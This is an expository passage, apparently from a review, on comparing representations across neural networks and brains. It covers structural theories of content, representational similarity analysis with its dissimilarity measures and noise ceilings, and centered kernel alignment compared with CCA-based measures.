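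Laakso and Cottrell measured the correlation between one network and another, but O'Brien and Opie's theory requires measuring the correlation between a network and the domain it represents. Townsend's comparison with the Munsell colour system was a test of this kind.

If the distances in two networks both closely match those in the domain, they must also partly match each other. For example, if each set of distances correlates at 0.9 with those in the domain, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. But the distances in two networks could correlate perfectly with each other and not at all with those in the domain, for instance if both networks had learned the same irrelevant feature of the training photographs.

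### Structure is cheap

Resemblance is a weak basis for content because a structure can resemble too many things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) traces this concern back at least to the mathematician Max Newman. In 1928, Newman observed that any collection with the right number of members can be said to have any structure if we can choose which relations count.

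Limiting the relations to distances helps, but two networks with matching distances may still represent different things. Suppose a network places six hues at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. Neighbouring hues are 1 unit apart, hues two steps apart are 1.73 units apart, and opposite hues are 2 units apart. Six towns spaced evenly around a circular lake have the same pattern of distances, as do the even hours on a clock face, so the distances alone don't show that the network represents colour.

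Even if we know that two networks represent the same six hues, we can't tell from the distances which point is which colour. Swapping yellow with magenta and green with blue, while leaving red and cyan in place, flips the circle and keeps all fifteen distances the same. There are six such flips and six rotations, counting the one that leaves everything in place, so 12 of the 720 ways to assign the six hues to the six points fit the distances perfectly.

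Suppose two networks have the same units, but network B's patterns for yellow and magenta are those of network A swapped, as are its patterns for green and blue. The distances between colour patterns in one network correlate at exactly 1 with the corresponding distances in the other. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case in people, where one person's experience of colour is systematically inverted relative to another's, yet both judge the same pairs of colours to be alike.

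Laakso and Cottrell did not have to choose among the 12 assignments, because they labelled every point with the stimulus that produced it. This is reasonable in an experiment, but the label records what caused the activation, not its distance from other activations. Their measure therefore relies on a causal link to the world as well as on structure, so a philosopher who wants relations alone to fix content cannot use it.

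### Matching without labels

Could someone recover the labels from the distances? Gromov–Wasserstein alignment is a method that attempts this. It takes two tables of distances, D and E, and searches for the pairing of items that makes the tables agree as closely as possible. It also permits partial pairings, in which an item in one system is divided among several in the other. If Γᵢₖ is the share of weight that links item i in the first system to item k in the second, the method minimises

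Σ (Dᵢⱼ − Eₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l, and every item in each system has the same total weight. The cost is low when items that are close together in the first system are linked to items that are close together in the second. Because the search can get stuck on a pairing that is only the best of its immediate neighbours, researchers usually run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest cost.

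The labels matter in the earlier three-input example, where networks X and Z formed the same triangle but with b and c swapped. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment would pair X's b with Z's c and X's c with Z's b. This would give a distance of zero, even though b and c are matched to the wrong inputs.

Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied the method to human colour judgements in *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?* (2025). They collected ratings of how similar people found pairs drawn from 93 colours and pooled them within groups of participants. They then aligned the groups without using the colour labels and checked whether each colour was matched with itself. A random one-to-one pairing would match one colour correctly on average. Groups of people with typical colour vision aligned correctly with one another, as did groups of colour-blind people, but typical groups did not align with colour-blind groups.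 In a related 2024 study of the same colours, Kawakita and colleagues found that typical participants' judgements aligned well with those of the language model GPT-4, and less well with those of the older GPT-3.5.

The correct matches show that human colour similarity is not as symmetrical as six evenly spaced hues. If it were, a flipped or rotated pairing would have fitted just as well. This makes it harder to defend the idea of an inverted colour circle, in which someone has the same experiences as other people but attached to different colours. Such a person would give different similarity judgements unless the swap preserved all the distances. The matches don't rule out a person whose experiences are of another kind but have the same structure. Because the results come from group averages, individuals may still differ from their group.

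### What brain data can show about content

Neuroscientists face the same question when they use RSA to compare distances among brain responses with distances in a model or in people's judgements. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2021 that the method gives real but incomplete evidence about content. If a brain region's responses to animals have the same structure as a classification of animals, researchers have some reason to think the region represents those categories. They take the content from the classification, which they already know how to interpret.

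Roskies saw two gaps in this evidence. The first is that brain scanners record blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a huge number of neurons. The experimenter constructs a voxel's value, which has no effect on the brain and so cannot be the vehicle of representation. At best it stands in for some unidentified group of neurons. Artificial networks largely avoid this problem because researchers can record every unit.

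The other gap, which Roskies considered more serious, applies to both. RSA can show that a structure is present without showing that any later stage of processing uses it. She therefore called what RSA finds "provisional representations". Behavioural evidence can strengthen the case that the structure is used. In a 2014 study that she discusses, Ian Charest and others found that individual differences in how people's brains arranged familiar objects predicted differences in how similar those people judged the objects to be. This is still a correlation, but the arrangement probably has something to do with the judgements.

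Roskies also suggested a way to recognise error. Suppose a brain region normally arranges animals by how dangerous they are, and one person's response to a mouse falls among the responses to lions and bears. We might say that this person's brain has misrepresented the mouse. This works for one-off mistakes, but a mistake that everybody made would become part of the normal arrangement.

### Does the system exploit the correspondence?

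Many philosophers who explain representation by structure now add a condition that addresses Roskies's second gap. The system must exploit the correspondence. Roughly, it must succeed at some task because its internal structure matches that of the things the task involves. Artiga (2026) lists Churchland, Shea, and O'Brien and Opie among defenders of different versions of this view.

Williams applies the condition to language models that receive and produce only text, and splits it into two requirements. The model's later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the thing they supposedly represent. If the distances among a frog's neural states happened to match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, the frog's brain might well use the distances among its neural states, but the match with the asteroids would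 have nothing to do with its success at catching flies.

Language models pose a more realistic version of the problem. Mostafa Abdou and others reported in 2021 that, within each of three language models, the distances between activations for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" modestly matched the distances between those colours in a standard space of perceived colour. But the way people use colour words in text may have a similar structure. Williams points out that a model could be exploiting a match with that structure, in which case its match with colour would be a side effect.

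Which match counts depends partly on the model's task, which Williams thinks is determined by its training. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people had heard the news. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what most people would write. A model further trained on human ratings of whether its answers are true or helpful has a different standard of success, under which "Warsaw" would be a mistake. But even a model that only predicts text might do so by first representing the facts, so the standard of success alone does not determine what its activations represent.

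If Williams is right, two networks can have identical distances between their representations and still represent different things. For example, two language models might arrange the names of countries and cities in exactly the same way, while one relies on the arrangement's match with geography and the other on its match with patterns of words.

Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities. Researchers would alter a model's activations to match the real-world structure more closely, then to match the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved performance more. This works only if the two structures differ somewhere, which they probably do. For example, "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

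Yida Chen and others came close to such a test in 2023. They trained a separate program to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations, then shifted the activations away from values that matched the city's true location. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams finds this suggestive, but notes that the researchers did not try the same thing with word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although they had chosen models trained only to predict text.

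## How did representational similarity analysis develop the idea?

Psychologists compared relations among representations well before Laakso and Cottrell applied the idea to artificial networks. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman had people judge how similar the outlines of 15 US states were, once from the states' names alone and once from drawings. The two sets of judgements had nearly the same structure, so people's mental images of the states apparently preserved the similarities among the real shapes.

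Shepard and Chipman used the term second-order isomorphism for a match between the relations among representations and the relations among the things they represent. In a first-order isomorphism, a representation would resemble the thing itself, as if something square in the brain stood for a square. Under a second-order isomorphism, the representation of a square should be more similar to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of light, but it need not be square.

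In 1998, Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this idea, which he summarized as "representation is representation of similarities." According to the theory, the visual system has a small number of detectors, each tuned to one reference shape. It encodes a new shape by how strongly each detector responds, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the shape's geometry. For example, a giraffe might excite a horse detector strongly and a car detector barely at all.

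Edelman also distinguished several degrees of faithfulness. At the least, different shapes must have different representations. A more faithful system also preserves each shape's nearest neighbour, which helps it generalise from familiar shapes to new ones. The most faithful system preserves the order of all the distances between shapes. With enough shapes, that order almost completely determines their arrangement, apart from its position, orientation and size.

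*The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), a commentary on Edelman's article, objected that similarity between things in the world is not clearly defined. A whale is like a shark in shape but like a cow in ancestry, so we must choose a description before we can say which it resembles more. Edelman's match between world and mind would then be a match between two descriptions. Edelman thought the exact choice of description was not critical. Researchers who use RSA can largely avoid the dispute because they specify which description they are testing, such as pixel differences between images or a division into animals and tools.

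### Data with no common units

In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) set out to connect three branches of neuroscience: recordings of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models. An electrode records a neuron's electrical spikes, a scanner measures blood oxygen in a voxel, and a model produces activations. None of these has an obvious counterpart in the others. Behavioural data may consist only of reaction times or errors in telling two pictures apart.

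Matching neurons is difficult even between two people, because they have different numbers of them. In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, Kriegeskorte (2009) compares fine patterns of brain activity to fingerprints, which differ from person to person. He compares the brain regions that contain these patterns to fingers, which do the same job in everyone.

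Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares different kinds of data by turning each into a dissimilarity matrix over the same stimuli. Kriegeskorte credits Laakso and Cottrell with doing this earlier for the hidden layers of artificial networks. RSA extended the comparison to anything that yields a dissimilarity for each pair of stimuli, including people's errors, because people confuse similar pictures more often. A hypothesis can also be written as a matrix. For example, if a researcher thinks a brain region distinguishes only animals from tools, they can enter 0 for every pair within a category and 1 for every pair across categories.

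### The procedure

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes three basic steps in RSA: estimating the response pattern for each stimulus, computing the dissimilarity between every pair of patterns, and correlating the resulting matrix with another. This is Laakso and Cottrell's procedure, except that the patterns may also come from voxels or neurons, and researchers can choose among several dissimilarity measures and ways to compare the matrices.

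Researchers usually test whether the correlation is statistically significant by repeatedly shuffling the stimulus labels on one matrix and recomputing the correlation each time, for thousands of shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original.

Researchers shuffle the stimulus labels because the entries in a matrix are not independent. With 92 stimuli there are 4,186 pairs, but each stimulus belongs to 91 of them, so one badly measured response distorts 91 entries. A standard significance test for correlations would treat every entry as separate evidence. Shuffling labels moves whole rows and columns together, which preserves the dependence. The test needs enough stimuli to produce a small p-value. Three stimuli have only six possible orders, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6.

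A low p-value is evidence that two matrices are related, but the relation may be weak or uninteresting. Two colour networks that agreed only on which samples were red, green and so on would easily produce a low p-value.

### What the dissimilarity ignores

Laakso and Cottrell used Euclidean distance. Many RSA studies instead use one minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns, calculated across neurons, voxels or units. This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. The correlation compares responses to two stimuli within one system and is separate from the later correlation between matrices.

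The choice can reverse which stimuli count as similar. Suppose a layer has three units and its response to one stimulus is (1, 2, 3). The table gives the dissimilarity between this response and three others.

| Dissimilarity between x and y | Formula | (2, 4, 6) | (11, 12, 13) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² | 3.74 | 17.32 | 2.83 |
| Cosine | 1 − Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
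| One minus correlation | the cosine formula, after subtracting each pattern's own mean | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The pattern (3, 2, 1) is the closest of the three by Euclidean distance but the farthest by the other two measures. Cosine dissimilarity ignores the length of each pattern, so doubling every activation doesn't change it. One minus correlation also ignores each pattern's mean, so adding 10 to every activation doesn't change it either.

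Neuroscientists often have good reason to remove the mean from each activity pattern. Each voxel averages the activity of many neurons, which exaggerates the overall level of activity relative to the finer pattern. But if a region distinguishes two stimuli only by responding more strongly to one of them, removing the mean and size hides the distinction. Correlation distance can also create false distinctions. Two stimuli that evoke no response produce only noise, and two patterns of noise have a correlation near 0, so their dissimilarity is about 1.

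Another drawback of one minus correlation for artificial networks is that it is not invariant to all orthogonal transformations. For example, reversing the sign of the first unit turns (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) into (−1, 2, 3) and (−3, 2, 1). This is a reflection, so their Euclidean distance is still 2.83, but one minus their correlation falls from 2 to 0.09. Reordering the units changes neither value. An RSA score therefore has the invariances described earlier for the correlation of distances only if its dissimilarity measure has them too.

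Noise in brain data makes patterns look farther apart than they are. Suppose two stimuli evoke identical responses in 100 voxels, and measurement adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each value. The difference in each voxel then has a variance of 2, so the squared Euclidean distance averages 200 instead of 0.

Cross-validation removes this bias by using two independent sets of measurements. For each voxel, researchers multiply the difference in the first set by the difference in the second, instead of squaring a single difference. The noise in the two sets is unrelated, so its contribution averages to zero. Individual results can be negative, and discarding the negative ones would bring back the bias.

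The cross-validated Mahalanobis dissimilarity also takes account of how noise varies and is correlated across voxels. If x₁ and y₁ are the responses in the first set, x₂ and y₂ are those in the second, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, it equals

(x₁ − y₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x₂ − y₂).

This gives less weight to differences in directions where the noise is large. The result is closer to a measure of how easily a later stage of processing could tell the stimuli apart than to the raw distance between them. Most artificial networks give the same activations each time they receive the same input, so they have no such measurement noise to correct.

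### What the comparison ignores

The usual ways to compare two matrices differ in how much of the information in the distances they use. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity both ignore the overall scale of the entries, but only Pearson correlation also ignores a constant added to every entry. Cosine similarity therefore suits dissimilarities for which zero means "no difference". Cross-validated dissimilarities have this property, but ordinary distances inflated by noise do not.

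Spearman and Kendall correlations use only the order of the distances. Kriegeskorte and Kievit say researchers often choose a rank correlation when they cannot assume that one set of dissimilarities is a linear function of the other, such as when comparing a brain scan with a model. But rank correlations lose geometric detail. Three stimuli with distances of 3, 4 and 5 form a right-angled triangle, while distances of 3, 3.1 and 6 put them almost on a straight line. The Spearman correlation between these two lists is 1, and the Pearson correlation is 0.88.

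Kendall's method takes every pair of entries in one matrix and checks whether the corresponding entries in the other matrix are in the same order. The basic version, tau-a, subtracts the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divides by the total number of comparisons. Another common version, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties, which can favour a crude hypothesis over a detailed one.

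Four stimuli in two categories of two give six distances and 15 comparisons between distances. Suppose both within-category distances between brain responses are smaller than all four between-category distances. A hypothesis that predicts only this contrast gets 8 comparisons right and leaves 7 tied. A more detailed hypothesis that predicts the full order gets 12 right and 3 wrong. Tau-a gives the simple hypothesis 8/15 = 0.53 and the detailed one 9/15 = 0.60. Tau-b raises the simple hypothesis to 0.73 and leaves the detailed one at 0.60, so the simple hypothesis scores higher. Spearman's correlation also favors hypotheses that predict ties, so methodologists recommend tau-a or a version of Spearman's that averages over random ways of breaking ties.

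### Monkeys and humans

The classic application is a comparison of inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, in monkeys and humans. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used 92 photographs of objects, including faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts. The monkey data were spike rates from 674 neurons in two animals. Another team had recorded these neurons one at a time. The human data came from brain scans of four people, with 316 voxels per person, each about 2 millimetres on a side.

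The researchers built a dissimilarity matrix for each species, using one minus correlation as the measure, and averaged the human matrices over people and sessions. They then compared the matrices across species using Pearson correlation and tested the correlations by shuffling the labels 10,000 times.

| Pairs of photographs | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
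| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of humans | 0.66 |
| Both of faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both of human faces | −0.05 |
| Both of animal faces | 0.12 |

All but the last two were statistically significant. In both species, the responses formed separate clusters for animate and inanimate objects, and within the animate cluster, for faces and bodies. The researchers had not given the clustering method any categories.

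The correlation of 0.49 is less informative by itself than it may appear, because two regions can correlate substantially despite a major difference in organisation. Within the human brain, inferior temporal cortex correlated at 0.38 with early visual cortex, which hardly separated animate from inanimate objects. The correlations within categories are better evidence that the species share more than a division into categories, although those for inanimate objects are modest. The absence of a match among human faces or among animal faces may be due to a lack of data, since each set had only 12 photographs. Alternatively, each species may represent faces of its own kind in a special way.

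RSA can also connect these responses to behaviour. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) found that people tend to judge two objects as similar when the objects evoke similar patterns in human inferior temporal cortex. This region explained the judgements better than early visual cortex or any of the computational models tested. But the judgements separated humans from other animals, and artificial objects from natural ones, more sharply than the brain responses did.

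Studies of colour illustrate how the arrangement of brain responses differs from the information they contain. In one scanning experiment that Kriegeskorte and Kievit review, researchers could most accurately identify the colour a person was viewing from responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But in V4, a later area, the distances between responses matched how similar the colours look to people, while in V1 they did not.

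### Language models and their own behaviour

In artificial networks, researchers can record both the behaviour and every activation. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used RSA to test how much of a language model's internal arrangement of words could be recovered from its answers. They tested eight models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 common English nouns.

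In a forced-choice task, the model received a noun and 16 candidates, and had to pick the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials per noun, every other noun appeared once as a candidate. In a free-association task, the model gave five words of its own for each noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total.

For each task, the researchers counted how often the model gave each response to each noun, and gave less weight to responses that were common overall. They measured the behavioural similarity of two nouns by the cosine similarity between their weighted response counts. They measured internal similarity by the cosine similarity between the model's activations for the two nouns, after subtracting each unit's average over the vocabulary. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the behavioural and internal similarities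 over 500,000 pairs of nouns.

The correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the activations. A third comparison, with the average similarities inside the other seven models, gave a correlation of 0.74. The other models' activations therefore predicted a model's internal similarities much better than its own answers did.

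The weak result for free association may be due more to the task than to the models. Two related nouns can evoke different words, leaving few shared responses to compare, whereas forced choice compares every noun with every other. How the researchers obtained activations also mattered. The correlation with the other models was 0.57 when they averaged a noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, and about 0.8 when they used a single prompt that focused on the noun. Any RSA study of language models involves similar choices, because a word's activation pattern depends on its context.

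### How high could the score be?

Noise in brain or behavioural data limits how well even a perfect model can score, and an estimate of this limit is called a noise ceiling. One way to estimate it is to measure how well people agree with one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of sentences that include idioms, sarcasm and Gen Z slang. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and used the similarity between the groups as an upper bound for the models.

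The correlation between the two groups' matrices is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it because both groups' ratings contain noise. If the noise in the two groups is independent and equally large, and their matrices correlate at 0.64, a model that captured the shared human structure perfectly would correlate with either group at √0.64 = 0.8.

The standard method in RSA comes from *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) and estimates a range for the highest score the data allow. Correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's gives an upper estimate, which is slightly too high because the average includes that person's own noise. Leaving that person out of the average gives a lower estimate. A model that scores 0.3 when the range is 0.3 to 0.35 has done about as well as the data allow, but the same score would leave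 much unexplained if the range were 0.7 to 0.75.

### New subjects and new stimuli

Most RSA studies test whether a result would hold for new people who see the same stimuli. Researchers compute a score for each person and apply an ordinary statistical test to the scores. In studies of artificial networks, separately trained copies can take the place of people.

Shuffling labels does not test whether the result would hold for new stimuli, because every shuffle uses the original stimuli. For that, researchers use the bootstrap, which draws many random samples of stimuli from the original set, allowing repeats within a sample, and recomputes the score for each. The spread of the scores indicates how much the result depends on the particular stimuli. The bootstrap can't correct for a set in which two properties always occur together.

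Generalising to new people and new stimuli at once is harder. Resampling both counts the measurement noise roughly three times, which makes the result look much more uncertain than it is. A Python toolbox published in 2025 by the Kriegeskorte Lab and collaborators corrects for this. It also handles models with adjustable parameters, which researchers should fit on some people or stimuli and test on others. Schiekiera and colleagues similarly fitted their prediction on 4,000 nouns and tested it on the other 1,000 when they studied whether behaviour could help predict a model's internal similarities. Adding the behavioural data to information from other models raised the share of variation explained only from 0.569 to 0.587.

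The toolbox also includes comparisons that account for the dependence among a matrix's entries. Ordinary Pearson and cosine comparisons treat the 91 entries involving one photograph as independent measurements. "Whitened" versions weight the entries using the expected correlations among their errors, which makes it easier to tell which of two models fits better. If the noise is independent and equal across stimuli, the whitened cosine similarity between matrices of squared Euclidean distances equals linear CKA.

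## How does centered kernel alignment work, and why did it displace earlier measures?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) has the same two stages as RSA, but it fills each network's table with dot products instead of dissimilarities. For two representations R and S of the same n inputs, the usual version, linear CKA, takes four steps:

1. Subtract each unit's average over the inputs from its activations.
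2. Within each network, compute the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives the Gram matrices K = RRᵀ and L = SSᵀ.
3. Multiply each entry of K by the corresponding entry of L, and add up the products.
4. Divide the total by √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²).

Centered kernel alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each written out as one long list of numbers. After centring, the dot product of an input's response with itself is that response's squared distance from the average response. The dot product of the responses to two different inputs is positive when they depart from the average in similar directions and negative when they depart in opposite directions.

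Networks X and Z of the three-input example have the following Gram matrices, with all entries in ninths:

| Network | a·a | b·b | c·c | a·b | a·c | b·c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 52 | 73 | −2 | −23 | −50 |
| Z | 25 | 73 | 52 | −23 | −2 | −50 |

Each entry for a pair of different inputs appears twice in the full matrix, so the products of corresponding entries add up to 625 + 3,796 + 3,796 + 2 × (46 + 46 + 2,500) = 13,401. The same calculation with two copies of either matrix gives 14,724. Linear CKA is 13,401/14,724, or about 0.91.

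The correlation of distances for this pair is only 0.5. CKA is higher because the networks share how far each input lies from the average response and the overall level of the entries, which affect CKA but not the correlation.

Dividing the sum in step 3 by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and others introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. HSIC grows with the size of the activations. The division in step 4 removes this effect, which makes CKA invariant to uniform scaling.

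### From pairs of inputs to pairs of units

The sum in step 3 seems to be only about pairs of inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that it is also about pairs of units. Let rᵢₖ be the activation of unit k for input i in the first network, and sᵢₗ the activation of unit l for the same input in the second. Each Gram entry is itself a sum over units, so

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ rᵢₖrⱼₖ)(Σₗ sᵢₗsⱼₗ).

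Multiplying out the brackets and adding over inputs before units gives

Σₖₗ (Σᵢ rᵢₖsᵢₗ)(Σⱼ rⱼₖsⱼₗ) = Σₖₗ (Σᵢ rᵢₖsᵢₗ)².

Both inner sums equal the dot product, over all the inputs, between unit k of one network and unit l of the other. Comparing the two tables of similarities among inputs therefore gives the same total as summing the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. For X and Z, the four dot products between units are 8, −3, −16/3 and 8. Their squares add up to 13,401/81, or about 165.4, which matches the total from the tables.

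So CKA measures how much the two layers have features in common, even though it never matches units. The score can't be negative, because the identity expresses it as a sum of squares divided by a positive number. The identity also saves computation, since with 10,000 images and two layers of 64 units, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, but there are only 4,096 pairs of units.

If each layer has a single unit, linear CKA reduces to the squared Pearson correlation between the two units, so a CKA of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5.

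A score of zero means that no unit in one network is linearly correlated with any unit in the other, but the networks may still be related. Suppose networks V and W have one unit each, and that for inputs a, b and c, V's activations are −1, 1 and 0 and W's are 1, 1 and −2. The dot product is −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so linear CKA is 0. Yet W's activation is always three times the square of V's, minus 2, so V's activation fully determines W's.

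### Other kernels

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs' activation patterns and returns a number for how similar they are, with the restriction that this number must be a dot product in some space of features. The plain dot product is the linear kernel. The main alternative is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two patterns and σ, the bandwidth, sets the scale at which distances matter. Similarity is 1 at a distance of zero, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. Beyond that it is close to zero, so two inputs 3σ apart and two inputs 6σ apart count as almost equally dissimilar. With a small bandwidth, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, the score emphasises local structure over the overall layout.

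To compute RBF CKA, we replace the dot products in step 2 with these kernel values, then centre each matrix by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance within each network, so doubling every activation doubles σ and leaves the score unchanged.

With an RBF kernel, HSIC over the whole distribution of inputs is zero only if the two representations are statistically independent, so it can detect relations that the linear kernel misses. When σ equals the median distance, V and W score 0.26.

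If the bandwidth σ is very large, the Gaussian kernel gives almost the same score as linear CKA. The kernel is then approximately 1 − d²/2σ², and centring removes the 1 and turns the squared distances back into dot products. Alvarez proved this convergence in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*. If σ is very small, every input is similar only to itself, and both Gram matrices approach the identity matrix. The score is then useless for comparing networks, because any two that give every input a different response score close to 1. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear kernel by default.

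### Origin in kernel learning

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, designed CKA to choose kernels for algorithms that learn from a table of similarities between examples, not to compare neural networks. A poor kernel makes the task hard to learn, so they compared each candidate with an ideal kernel built from the correct labels. If the labels are +1 and −1, the ideal similarity of two examples is the product of their labels.

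Nello Cristianini and others had proposed a similar score in 2001 without the centring, so adding a constant to every similarity could change the score. For example, half the points in a dataset might lie at −1 on a line and have the label −1, while the other half lie at 1 and have the label +1. A kernel that multiplies two points' positions and adds 1 gives a similarity of 2 for points on the same side and 0 for points on opposite sides. This kernel separates the labels perfectly, but its uncentred score is only 0.71, because the ideal similarities are 1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones. Centring removes the added constant and raises the score to 1.

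Centring also mattered on real data. Cortes and colleagues measured the correlation between the alignment of various kernels and their accuracy on five datasets. With centring, the correlation was at least 0.94 on every dataset. Without centring, it was between 0.86 and 0.99 on four datasets and −0.45 on the fifth.

### The measures that came before

In deep learning, the most prominent earlier measures used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes each unit as a list of n activations, one per input, and therefore as a point in n-dimensional space. A layer is the subspace its units span, which contains every weighted sum of them.

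CCA compares two such subspaces. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The similarity score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares.

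CCA gives as much weight to a direction in which activations barely vary as to one that accounts for most of their variation. Raghu and colleagues considered many of the low-variance directions to be mostly noise, so their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first keeps only enough of the highest-variance directions to account for 99 per cent of each layer's variance. It then applies CCA to those directions.

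They used it to show that a layer can rely on far fewer directions than it has units. In one image classifier, they kept only the 25 directions of a 512-unit layer that best matched a separately trained copy, and the network had nearly its original accuracy without retraining. They also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the layers nearest the input generally settled first.

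In 2018, Ari Morcos and others proposed another remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of one layer's activity.

Linear regression predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the other network's units, and R² is the share of variance these predictions explain. Stretching the predicting network's activations along one direction doesn't change R², since the weights can compensate, but stretching the predicted network's activations does, because errors along the stretched direction then count for more.

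The Procrustes method, which finds the best rotation or reflection, is closer to CKA than it looks. For centred representations, the smallest possible squared difference after rotation is

‖R‖² + ‖S‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of RᵀS).

Here ‖R‖² is the sum of R's squared entries, and RᵀS is the table of dot products between units from the derivation of CKA. Its singular values measure how strongly the two layers vary together along a series of paired directions. Procrustes adds these values, whereas CKA adds their squares, so CKA depends more on the strongest shared directions. For X and Z the singular values are 12.3 and 3.9. The larger contributes 76 per cent of the Procrustes sum but 91 per cent of the CKA sum.

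The table shows these measures between X and Z, and between X and a network with only X's first unit. It gives Procrustes as a cosine, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Measure | Unaffected by invertible linear transformations? | X and Z | X and its first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | only if the same directions survive the cut | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression | in the predicting network only | 1 | 1 or 0.52 |
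| Procrustes | no | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Linear CKA | no | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Correlation of distances | no | 0.5 | 0 |

CCA gives the second pair a perfect score because it compares only as many directions as the narrower layer has. Here that layer is X's first unit, which X contains, so the rest of X doesn't affect the score. Regression gives 1 for predicting the first unit from X and 0.52 for predicting X from the first unit.

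### Why CCA fails on wide layers

CCA gives X and Z a perfect score for a different reason: they span the same subspace after centring. Centring makes each unit's activations sum to zero over the inputs. With three inputs, all such lists of activations lie in the same two-dimensional space, and two units are enough to span it.

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about layers with at least as many units as inputs, stated earlier, rests on the same idea. Let R and R′ be two representations of n inputs, each with p units, where p is at least n, and suppose that both have full rank (no row is a weighted sum of the others). The proof constructs a transformation that turns one into the other:

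1. Add p − n further rows to R to make a square matrix that has an inverse. This is possible because the rows of R are independent. Do the same to R′.
2. Multiply the inverse of the enlarged R by the enlarged R′, and call the result A. As a product of two invertible matrices, A is invertible.
3. The enlarged R times A is the enlarged R′. The first n rows of this equation read RA = R′.
4. A measure that is invariant to invertible linear transformations can't distinguish R from RA, so it can't distinguish R from R′.

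R therefore matches R′ as well as it matches itself, so any two such layers get a perfect score, whatever the networks have learned. For measures that centre the activations first, the problem begins with one unit fewer, because the rows of a centred matrix sum to zero, which limits its rank to n − 1.

These conditions are realistic for image networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and each filter at each position counts as a unit. Sixteen filters on an image of 32 by 32 pixels make 16,384 units, more than the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Kornblith and colleagues thought it unnatural that comparing two networks might take more examples than training them.

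Orthogonal transformations don't cause this problem, because they cannot turn an arbitrary arrangement of inputs into any other.

### Does the scale of a direction matter?

The theorem shows that invariance to invertible linear transformations is impractical when inputs are few. It doesn't show that this invariance is wrong in principle. The argument that the next layer can undo any such transformation, which Klabunde and colleagues also attribute to Raghu and colleagues, still has to be answered. Suppose the next layer multiplies R by its weights B, adds constants c and applies a function f. For any invertible matrix A,

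f(RB + c) = f((RA)(A⁻¹B) + c).

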